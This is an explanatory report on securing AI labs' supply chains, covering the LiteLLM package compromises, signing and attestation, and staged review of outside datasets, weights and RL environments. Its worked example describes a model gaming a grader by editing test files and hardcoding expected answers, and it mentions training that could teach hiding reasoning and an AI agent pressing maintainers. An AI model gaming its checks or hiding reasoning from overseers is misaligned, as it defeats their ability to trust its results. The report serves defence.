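A build attestation records how the publisher made a file, which a signature alone doesn't show. It is a signed statement, normally from the build system, that a file with a given hash came from a given version of the source code by a given procedure. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open standard, grades these records. At build level 1, a record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build steps, so someone who controls the build script can't easily forge the record. None of these levels requires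 anyone to have reviewed the source code.

A model is a folder of files, so the publisher hashes each file and signs the list of hashes. The list should include the configuration file as well as the weights. For example, changing the YaRN factor in DeepSeek-V4's configuration would alter how the model handles long text without changing any weights. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025, and NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its own catalogue. An adapter from an unknown contributor may well be unsigned.

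A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For software, it names every package and version, including the packages that other packages bring in. For a model, it should also name the base model, the datasets and the training code. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can both describe models and datasets. The list is most useful after something has gone wrong, because a lab that learns of a malicious package can look up which training runs used it. But a contributor who trained on a questionable dataset can leave it off the list.

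### Attacks that avoid the reviewers

The Minnesota researchers and the AI agent in the AISI incident both had to persuade a maintainer to accept a change, but someone who steals a package's publishing credentials can release malicious code directly. That code never appears in a diff, so careful reading and a second approver don't help. The XZ attacker used both routes, putting part of the backdoor in the repository and part only in the release archive.

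In 2026 attackers twice bypassed the reviewers of LiteLLM, a Python package that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. Developers often give it their access keys for all those models, which makes it an attractive target. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, reports that LiteLLM is downloaded more than 95 million times a month.

The first attack began with Trivy, a program that scans software for security problems. According to Akamai, a group called TeamPCP had stolen an access token by exploiting a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's repository. On March 19, the attackers pointed version labels of Trivy's GitHub plug-in to malicious code, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that they changed 75 of the 76 labels. A project that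 requested the plug-in by one of those labels got the malicious code without changing anything itself. Requesting it by the hash of a particular commit would have returned the original.

LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner in its automated build without pinning the version. Dholakia and Jaff explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that every build step shared one environment, which also held long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The compromised scanner could therefore read those credentials.

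On March 24, the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions to PyPI, the public library of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* of March 2026 says that nobody had put malicious code into the project's main repository, so reviewing every change there would not have revealed the attack. The packages collected passwords, cloud credentials and access keys from computers that installed them. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. According to Snyk, an engineer found the malware because a mistake in it made a computer run out of memory. Freund's discovery of the XZ backdoor was similarly lucky.

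The damage took much longer to work out. In August the security firm CloudSEK identified more than 2,500 affected organisations and about 434,000 build pipelines, the automated systems that assemble and test software. According to *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (paddo, 2026), CloudSEK got these figures from stolen data that the attackers had left in public. People who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, were not affected because its build used fixed versions.

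Mercor, which supplies training data to AI labs, was one of the companies affected. A lab that kept LiteLLM off its own computers could therefore still have had confidential material at a supplier that used it. Theft is the obvious danger, since a supplier's files can reveal what a lab is training its models to do. An intruder who could also change those files might add poisoned examples after the lab had reviewed a sample. If the lab had recorded a hash of every delivery before March 24, it could at least confirm that its copies of those deliveries hadn't changed. The hashes wouldn't show whether an intruder had tampered with data the supplier prepared during the breach.

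### Why the hardening did not prevent October

LiteLLM responded to the March attack by replacing its credentials, rebuilding its release system and bringing in outside investigators. It also checked its old releases by downloading each published package, computing its hash and comparing the contents with the matching commit in the repository. It signed its Docker images starting with the first release from the new system.

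Dholakia and Jaff wrote that this kind of release auditing would ensure "your releases are safe" even if somebody stole publishing credentials or altered a published file. A signature can show that LiteLLM's release system produced a file, but not that the file is safe, because the system itself can produce a malicious one. On October 21, the pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0, according to LiteLLM's later account.

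*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to an error on May 27, when somebody accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to a platform that LiteLLM used for running AI agents. The team quickly removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but never revoked it. The platform held a GitHub access token so that the agents could submit pull requests. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's entire GitHub organisation, rather than being limited to that job.

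On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and took the owner's token. With it they also stole two engineers' tokens. They tried to change the release system through an ordinary proposal but couldn't get the required approval, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the changed system took its source code from a lookalike repository under "Berri-AI" instead of LiteLLM's real one under "BerriAI".

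Publishing still required two approvals. Normally an engineer starts a release, and an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. That week the team had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers publish, because it wanted to release fixes more often. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang note that an owner's token would have been enough to remove the rule, but think the attacker used separate accounts to attract less attention.

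The main changes LiteLLM announced after March addressed different attacks:

| Change | What it helps prevent | Why it didn't stop the October attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions of build tools | A trusted tool changing without notice | The attacker got in through a leaked key |
| Separate environments for build steps | One bad tool reading every secret | The owner's token gave access to all the repositories |
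| Temporary publishing credentials | Theft of a long-lived publishing key | The real release system did the publishing |
| Signed images | Forged or altered releases | The release system also did the signing |

Most of these changes would probably have stopped or limited the March attack, but they protected the release system better than the accounts that controlled it. LiteLLM opened its agent platform to a public preview on May 8, more than a month after the new release system published its first version, and the platform's token could override that system. A lab that gives coding agents access to its repositories could make the same mistake. An agent that proposes changes doesn't need permission to merge them, let alone to rewrite the merging rules.

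In November LiteLLM switched to keyless signing, which removes the stored signing key. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the December instructions for checking that a signature came from a particular release workflow. This check would probably not have exposed the compromised October release, because the attacker had altered the real release system and a signature naming that system would still have been accurate.

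A build attestation that named the source repository could have exposed the attack if somebody had noticed the extra hyphen or, better, if software had rejected any source except the expected one. Comparing the package with its source commit, as LiteLLM did for old packages in March, should also have caught it. But somebody outside the release system would have had to do this before publication, because an attacker who can rewrite that system can also delete its checks.

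### How common package attacks are

Between the two LiteLLM attacks, TeamPCP published a malicious version of Mistral's Python package for sending requests to its models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* of May 2026 says Mistral never released this version, so users of this package also got code that hadn't gone through the project's normal release process. The malicious version stole credentials, and on computers in certain regions it had a one-in-six chance of trying to delete every file. The same campaign hit one other package on PyPI and more than 170 on npm, its JavaScript equivalent.

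These figures are hard to turn into a rate. A single campaign produced all of those packages, and 65 of them belonged to one company, UiPath, so counting packages exaggerates the number of independent attacks. LiteLLM's two compromises in seven months are also a poor guide to the risk for a typical package, because LiteLLM gets this much attention as a result of those compromises.

Repository takeovers are even harder to count, because they may leave no public trace. The LiteLLM attacker had the owner's access for 11 days before publishing anything, and deleted the records of some of the automated jobs they had run. If they had just copied what they wanted and left, the takeover might never have been counted.

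Download counts are better for estimating the reach of one release. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of version 1.107.0. The version was on PyPI for about 103 minutes. At 95 million downloads a month, LiteLLM would average roughly 226,000 in that time. Traffic varies, and the monthly figure dates from the March attack, but the gap suggests that many installations were set to use a specific older version. Neither figure measures how many organisations lost anything, because one company's automatic systems can download a package hundreds of times.

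If one of a lab's systems installs the newest version of everything once a day at a random time, it has about a 7% chance of installing a malicious version that is available for 103 minutes. If 50 systems do this at unrelated times, the chance that at least one installs it is about 98%. A lab that pins its versions and waits a week before accepting new ones would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases, but a week would have been too short for the XZ backdoor, which went unreported for more than a month. Waiting also delays security fixes, so the lab needs a quick way to approve urgent ones. It works only if other people install the new version first and notice what is wrong with it.

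None of this shows how likely an attacker is to change a lab's model. The malware in all three Python attacks stole credentials, and none of the accounts describes it altering training data or weights. Within about four and a half hours of the October release, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon cloud credentials gave access to. Martin reports that Wiz said this matched the behaviour of criminals who run AI services at their victims' expense.

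Package counts show that attackers often try to get into developers' computers, but they don't measure how often those attackers go on to reach a model, which depends on the lab. If the stolen credentials give write access to the lab's datasets or checkpoints, the attacker is already very close to reaching a model.

### Checking that a recipe produced the weights

The best way to check a build record for ordinary software is to build the program again. If the build is fully reproducible, anyone can start from the same source and get a file with the same hash. Repeating a model's training often produces a different hash, even when everyone involved is honest.

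One reason is that computers round numbers, so the order of a sum can change its result. In the common 64-bit number format,

$$(1+10^{16})-10^{16}=0,\qquad 1+(10^{16}-10^{16})=1.$$

A graphics processor (GPU) adds many numbers at once, and the order can differ between runs, which can change the result. The differences in the result are usually tiny, but they can grow because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

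A contributor can make training exactly repeatable by fixing the random numbers, the order of the data, the software versions and the type of hardware, and by choosing operations that always add in the same order, which are often slower. This is realistic for a small adapter trained on one GPU. If the lab repeats the training and gets weights with the same hash, it has very strong evidence that the declared data and script produce those weights. A pretraining run on thousands of GPUs is much harder to repeat exactly, and repeating it even approximately takes about as much compute as the original.

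The lab can use less compute by repeating only parts of the run. The contributor supplies a series of checkpoints and the data used between them. The lab picks some intervals at random, trains from the first checkpoint in each, and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. If the contributor secretly used different data in 100 of 1,000 intervals, repeating 20 intervals would have an 88% chance of including at least one of those 100. If the contributor cheated in only one interval, the chance of including it would be 2%.

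The lab also has to tolerate small differences from rounding, and a careful attacker could try to keep a change within that tolerance. Repeating parts of a run is therefore a good way to catch someone who trained on an entirely different dataset, but not someone who secretly added a few examples. Even an exact match doesn't show that the declared data is good.

The record for a dataset should include a hash for each file, the date and source of collection, every filtering step, and the name of any model that wrote part of it. Hashes are especially useful when the dataset is a list of web addresses, because the lab can reject any page whose contents have changed since the review. The lab will also lose some pages with harmless updates. It can avoid this by keeping its own copy of what it reviewed, where the law and the licences allow it.

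A signed record also makes somebody answerable for these statements. If a contributor declares that people wrote all 200,000 repairs and the lab later finds that a fine-tuned model wrote them, the lab knows whose other contributions to recheck. The signature doesn't prove that the statement is true, and a pseudonymous contributor may not care about being caught.

### Loading an outside file safely

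An outside weight file in pickle, Python's traditional format for saved objects, can contain malicious code that runs on a lab's computer as soon as a program loads the file. Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, avoids this by storing only tables of numbers and a short description of them. In 2025 PyTorch made a more restricted way of loading pickle files its default, but a lab should still ask for safetensors. The format does not protect against a backdoor in the model, because the backdoor is stored in the weights as numbers.

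A file format that stores only weights doesn't protect the lab if the model needs the contributor's own Python code to run. The lab should review that code like any other imported software, or write its own version. If the weights are available only as a pickle file, the lab can convert them in an isolated environment with no network connection and no credentials, and pass on only the converted file.

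Isolation matters for packages too. The October malware ran every time Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM, according to a Microsoft analysis that Martin cites. Keeping a suspicious package out of the training script is therefore not enough if it is installed on the same machine.

The tools that a lab uses for safety checks need the same treatment. LiteLLM ran Trivy to find security problems, and attackers got in through Trivy because it could read the publishing credentials. A program that scans models for backdoors is also outside code, and it needs access to the weights. A lab should run it on a copy of the weights, on a machine that can't reach the internet, change the original or publish anything.

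## Matching the depth of review to the contribution

Under proportionate review, a lab decides how thoroughly to check a contribution based on what the contribution could do to the model and how hard the damage would be to find and repair. Applying every available check to every contribution would leave the lab little time for other work. It would have to scan three-line formulas for backdoors and retrain a model to test a new graph-drawing library.

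### What should determine the depth

Four properties matter most, and each calls for a different kind of check:

- How much of the contribution the lab can inspect. If reading reveals little, as with weights, the lab has to rely on tests or make its own version.
- How far it reaches into the model. A reward that shapes a whole stage of reinforcement learning needs tests on many more subjects than a setting for one product.
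- Whether the lab can undo it. The harder it is to remove, the more evidence the lab needs before merging.
- How much the contributor controls. Someone who trained the weights could have hidden something in them, and someone who hosts the grader could change it later.

Averaging these into one score would hide important differences. The optimiser Muon is public and short, and its inventor does not control a lab's own implementation, so looking for a backdoor in it would waste time. But it affects nearly every weight from the first step, and a lab can remove it only by restarting training, so it needs a long series of trial runs. The crash-repair adapter is unreadable and entirely the contributor's work, but it is easy to remove if the lab keeps it separate. It needs scans and behavioural tests more than trials at five model sizes.

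A contributor can make a change look minor by splitting it into small parts. Twenty small datasets from one source may shift a model as much as one large dataset, but each might get only a light review. The lab should add up what it has taken from each source, and what it has merged since its last thorough test, and base the depth of review on both totals.

The incidents described earlier give little support for ranking contributors by reputation instead, though it is quick. Jia Tan did more than two years of apparently useful work on XZ before planting the backdoor. LiteLLM was a popular package when its own release system published malware. By contrast, the formula that Qwen adopted came from a pseudonymous Reddit user.

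A contributor's reputation is still somewhat informative, because a company that has supplied clean environments for years has more to lose than an account created last week. The lack of a track record is a good reason to add checks, especially on a contribution the lab can't read. But the lab shouldn't drop any checks for a contributor with a good record, because an attacker can build one or steal the account of somebody who has.

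### What existing rules say about changed models

Labs already have rules for deciding when a changed model needs a new safety assessment. Most of these rules depend on whether the model has become more capable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used only internally, this analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly". The October 2024 version was more specific, calling for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power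 adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated post-training improvements.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous capability threshold not addressed by an existing safeguards report. Examples include an unexpectedly capable incremental update and a significant change in how OpenAI offers a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. Every covered model gets automated tests, and an internal Safety Advisory Group can ask for slower "deep dives", such as testing by experts. A fine-tuned version of a model below the "High" threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe its capability has risen significantly.

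In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would revise this framework. It was still applying the framework in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold for the first time.

Google checks for changes after post-training runs but requires a full reassessment only under narrower conditions. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a later version of a released model needs one if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google believes that this increase could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, welcomes parts of the latest update but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment.

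The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has a broader trigger. As OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes it, a company updates its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the basis for accepting the risks. More post-training, a new use of the model or a serious incident could do that. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if, for example, the model's capabilities haven't materially changed.

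California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law doesn't define "substantially modified", so developers must judge whether adding an outside dataset qualifies. The opening summary of the California Legislature's *SB 53* also mentions an older requirement that relates more closely to provenance, under which developers must publish documentation about their training data when they release or substantially modify a generative AI system.

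A harmful contribution could avoid the capability triggers if it left a model's abilities unchanged but made it more willing to answer dangerous requests, as ordinary fine-tuning data did in experiments by Qi and colleagues. The new version would not meet the first part of Google's test. OpenAI's exemption for fine-tuned versions could apply if the original model was below the High threshold. The European trigger can cover weaker refusals, but only if the lab has noticed them.

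In the three labs' frameworks, and in these accounts of the European and Californian rules, an outside contribution doesn't trigger a reassessment by itself. The frameworks do include some related security measures. Google DeepMind's capability checks draw partly on a model's provenance, and its recommended security level for the most dangerous models may include reviewing training data for tampering and processing untrusted inputs in isolation. OpenAI calls for vetting software libraries and suppliers, and for requiring several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure, with a way to reverse them. Anthropic recommends central controls on outside software to prevent weight theft. It also plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, including training data that conflicts with its published principles for its models. But none of the three frameworks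 explains how to check a particular dataset, environment or adapter before training on it.

### A proposed schedule of checks

The table below is one proposal for filling that gap, based on the experiments and incidents described earlier. It isn't an established standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The "core safety tests" are the fixed set described earlier, from refusals to honesty in written reasoning.

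| Contribution | Inspection | Reproduction | Tests | Approvals | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Read the method and the complete list of runs | Write the lab's own version and repeat the gain at several model sizes | Training stability and the core safety tests | Owner, plus the safety approver if it changes pretraining or rewards | Save a checkpoint first, or budget for a restart |
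| Code | Read the changes since the last approved version and fix the versions of all dependencies | Build it from the source repository and compare the result with the published package | An isolated run, then the core safety tests if it affects training | Owner and a security engineer | Reinstall the old version and replace any credentials it could read |
| Dataset | Read a random sample, filter the rest and ask which models wrote any of it | Train small models with and without it | Core safety tests, repeated with the contributor's own prompts | Owner and safety approver | Add it late and keep the checkpoint from just before |
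| RL environment | Read the whole grader and find out which text it receives | Run it on the lab's machines and train a small model | Attempts to cheat it, core safety tests and a control model | Owner and safety approver | Keep the checkpoint from just before |
| Weights | Check the format, the changed layers and the training record | Train the lab's own version from inspected data, if possible | Core safety tests, backdoor scans and tests of every merged combination | Owner and safety approver, plus a senior manager if the lab can't retrain | Keep an adapter separate and retain the model without it |

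A lab should adjust these starting points using the four properties. If a dataset has only 300 examples, someone can read them all. A package that only draws graphs of training progress may never affect the weights, but it still needs isolation if it runs on a machine that holds checkpoints.

Some environments use a language model to grade answers. Reviewers can't read the whole grader in these cases, because most of it is weights. The lab should either use its own model instead or apply the checks in the table's last row to the contributor's grader as well.

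The evidence is stronger for some parts of the table than others. Experiments on open models clearly support testing data and environments for damage outside their own subject. The reason for requiring the senior manager's approval is a guess about incentives. A team that has to explain to an executive why it can't retrain an adapter may find a way to retrain it. No experiment has compared different combinations of approvers for model changes.

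### A coding environment from receipt to release

Suppose a lab finds a community-made RL environment with 2,000 coding tasks. In each task, the model must add a missing feature to a small program. The grader runs tests on the edited program and awards a point if they all pass. The contributor uses a pseudonym and offers to host the grader. The results below are invented to show how the decisions work.

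When the contribution arrives, a member of the coding team becomes its owner and stores a copy with its hash. The lab turns down the hosting offer because hosting would let the contributor change the scoring during training. The owner asks where the programs came from and whether a model wrote any of them. The review ends here if the contributor won't hand over the grader's code or if the lab has no right to use the programs.

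The owner then reads all 400 lines of the grader while a colleague tries to earn points without doing the tasks. The colleague finds that the model can edit the test files, so the owner moves them to where the model can't edit them. The grader also receives the model's written reasoning, which it doesn't need. The owner changes the grader to receive only the finished program, so that training can't teach the model to hide its reasoning from the grader.

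Next, the lab runs the grader on every task twice, once with the unfinished program and once with the contributor's reference solution. On 60 tasks the unfinished program earns the point, and on another 40 the reference solution fails to earn it. The lab deletes those 100 tasks and keeps 1,900. If a fifth of the tasks had failed, it would have returned the environment, because a collection with that many obvious errors probably has many subtle ones too.

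For the trial run, the owner trains a small model on machines with no internet connection. The scores rise quickly, and a reviewer reads 300 of the highest-scoring attempts. In four of them, the program recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without doing any calculation. That is only 1.3%, but all four received full marks, so more training would probably make this cheating more common. The lab adds fresh inputs to every test, discards the trained model and retrains from the original checkpoint. This time the reviewer finds no cheating in 300 attempts, which suggests a rate below 1%. If new forms of cheating had kept appearing after several repairs, the lab would have dropped the environment.

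The lab can now try the contribution on an isolated branch of the main model, as in the staged path described earlier. It compares the old model, the new one, and a control given the same amount of extra training on the lab's existing tasks. On a private set of coding problems, the new model solves 46% and the control 43%.

The lab also sends 2,300 dangerous requests to each model. The old model answers 23 of them harmfully and the new one 28, a rise of 0.2 percentage points. The lab had decided beforehand to accept a rise of no more than 0.5 points. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 0.8, so the true rise could still exceed the limit. The lab therefore collects 10,000 responses from each model. The old model now gives 100 harmful answers and the new one 120. The measured rise is still 0.2 points, but the upper end of the interval is just below 0.5,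 so the new model passes. The lab would have stopped the merge if the upper end had stayed above the limit, or if the new model had mentioned fewer of its shortcuts in its reasoning.

A model that gets better at coding may also get better at hacking. OpenAI says Astra, given the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A lab whose model is near this capability threshold should rerun its cybersecurity tests after adding any coding environment. If the model may have crossed the threshold, the lab needs to complete the full assessment in its safety framework before going further.

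The owner wants the three-point gain. The safety approver, who works outside the coding team, reads the results and some of the trial transcripts, and agrees on two conditions: the lab will use the environment only in the last part of reinforcement learning, and somebody will read the highest-scoring attempts again during the full-size run. Both sign off on one exact version. If the approver had refused, or hadn't answered by the deadline, the lab would have released its model without the environment.

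If the model starts cheating in a new way during the full-size run, the lab goes back to the checkpoint it saved before adding the environment. If it doesn't, and the finished model passes the core tests again, staff use it first, then a small share of customers, then everyone. The lab keeps the old model ready in case serious incidents become more common.

The owner's job continues after release. When the contributor publishes version 1.1 with 500 more tasks, the owner reads the changed lines of the grader, reruns the automatic checks and repeats the trial before the lab installs it, since the new tasks may reward a shortcut that the old ones didn't.

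### Labs rewrite most outside ideas

Labs seldom merge outsiders' work directly. Qwen's engineers wrote their own version of the Reddit formula, and Moonshot modified Muon heavily before using it in Kimi K2. If labs rework most outside ideas like this, attackers have few opportunities, and an elaborate review process would guard against a rare threat.

This is largely correct for techniques, so the table lists no backdoor scan for them. But a lab that writes its own version of an idea also copies any flaw in the idea, as it would with the KL penalty that AISI tested.

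Labs also use things they can't sensibly rewrite, such as PyTorch or hundreds of gigabytes of other people's code. In August 2026 OpenAI described requiring stronger isolation for work that runs untrusted code, whether a model or someone else wrote it. So at least one leading lab considers the risk serious enough to delay research. It is unknown how much outside data and code the closed labs use without rewriting it, so the remaining risk is hard to estimate.

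### Review costs time in a race

In its safety policy, Anthropic makes a serious argument against delay. It writes that if one developer pauses to add protections while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the responsible ones lose their ability to do safety research. A lab that spent weeks reviewing every contribution could fall behind in the same way.

However, reviewing one contribution needn't hold up a release. The coding environment in the example could go into the next version of the model instead. Leading labs have recently accepted much broader delays. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it was also holding back its largest planned run while it tested safeguards in smaller ones. Its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. In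 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

These pauses don't prove that review pays for itself. A rough calculation helps show when it would. Suppose a review delays a release by $c$ days and catches a fraction $d$ of serious flaws, and that each flaw it misses later costs $L$ days of repeated training. On average, the review saves time if the chance $p$ that a contribution has such a flaw satisfies

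$$p>\frac{c}{dL}.$$

With a three-day delay, a 70% catch rate and 30 days of repeated training, $p$ has to exceed about 14%. If running most checks alongside other work cuts the delay to one day, the threshold falls to about 5%. Many contributions are probably safer than that, so a lab that cares only about its schedule would be right to skip some reviews.

But $L$ includes only the lab's lost time, not the harm to everyone else, which is the reason to review contributions that are usually fine. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on what developers do, including whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. The lost time is still a good reason to start the quick checks early and run the slow ones in parallel.

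### Insiders' changes can be just as dangerous

Some of the best-documented failures came from inside labs, including the sycophantic GPT-4o update, Google's training run on written reasoning and, apparently, the Grok prompt change. A review process that first screens for outside changes would have missed all three.

Some rules already treat insiders and outsiders alike. SB 53 requires large developers to have a framework that covers protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification "by internal or external parties", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). For a future in which AI dramatically speeds up research, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to argue that even a malicious employee with the highest level of access couldn't use their models to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It expects this to require controls on everyone up to the chief executive,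 though it says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

That future may be close. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models.

The objection is right about testing. A colleague's reward signal affects the model as much as a stranger's, so it needs the same regression tests, and none of the four properties depends on who employs the contributor. The distinction still matters for provenance, because a lab can ask a colleague how they chose their examples, look through their earlier drafts and take away their access. With an outsider, the lab may have only the finished file and a username.

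The lab's own AI agents are hard to classify. They may have an employee's access, but given Epoch's results, a lab should check their methods as it would a stranger's.

### AI-generated submissions could overwhelm reviewers

An agent can produce a contribution faster than a person can read it. Open-source maintainers were already struggling with this at the start of 2026. In January, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool curl, announced that the project would stop paying for reports of security flaws. Stenberg wanted to discourage poorly researched reports, many of them AI-generated, that took up the maintainers' time.

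A single persistent agent can also take up a lot of attention, as one did in AISI's July 2026 incident, though that case is little evidence of how many such submissions projects receive.

Deeper review adds to the workload. If a lab received 1,000 contributions a month and each took three hours to check, it would need about 19 full-time reviewers. But the lab can safely leave some contributions unread as long as software keeps everything unapproved out of training.

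The lab could also require each contributor to supply source code, reference solutions and a list of all runs, and let automatic checks reject anything incomplete or broken. These checks should run the code and ignore the write-up. If they removed 90% of the submissions, two reviewers could handle the rest. If they wrongly rejected a good contribution, the lab would miss an improvement, but its model wouldn't become less safe.

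This works less well for material that nobody submits to the lab. Labs collect training data from public websites, which include AI-generated text and code. They also import packages that other people maintain. If those maintainers can't keep up with reviews, more bad changes will get through, even if the lab's own review queue is short. It would make sense for the lab to pay for reviewers in the projects it depends on.
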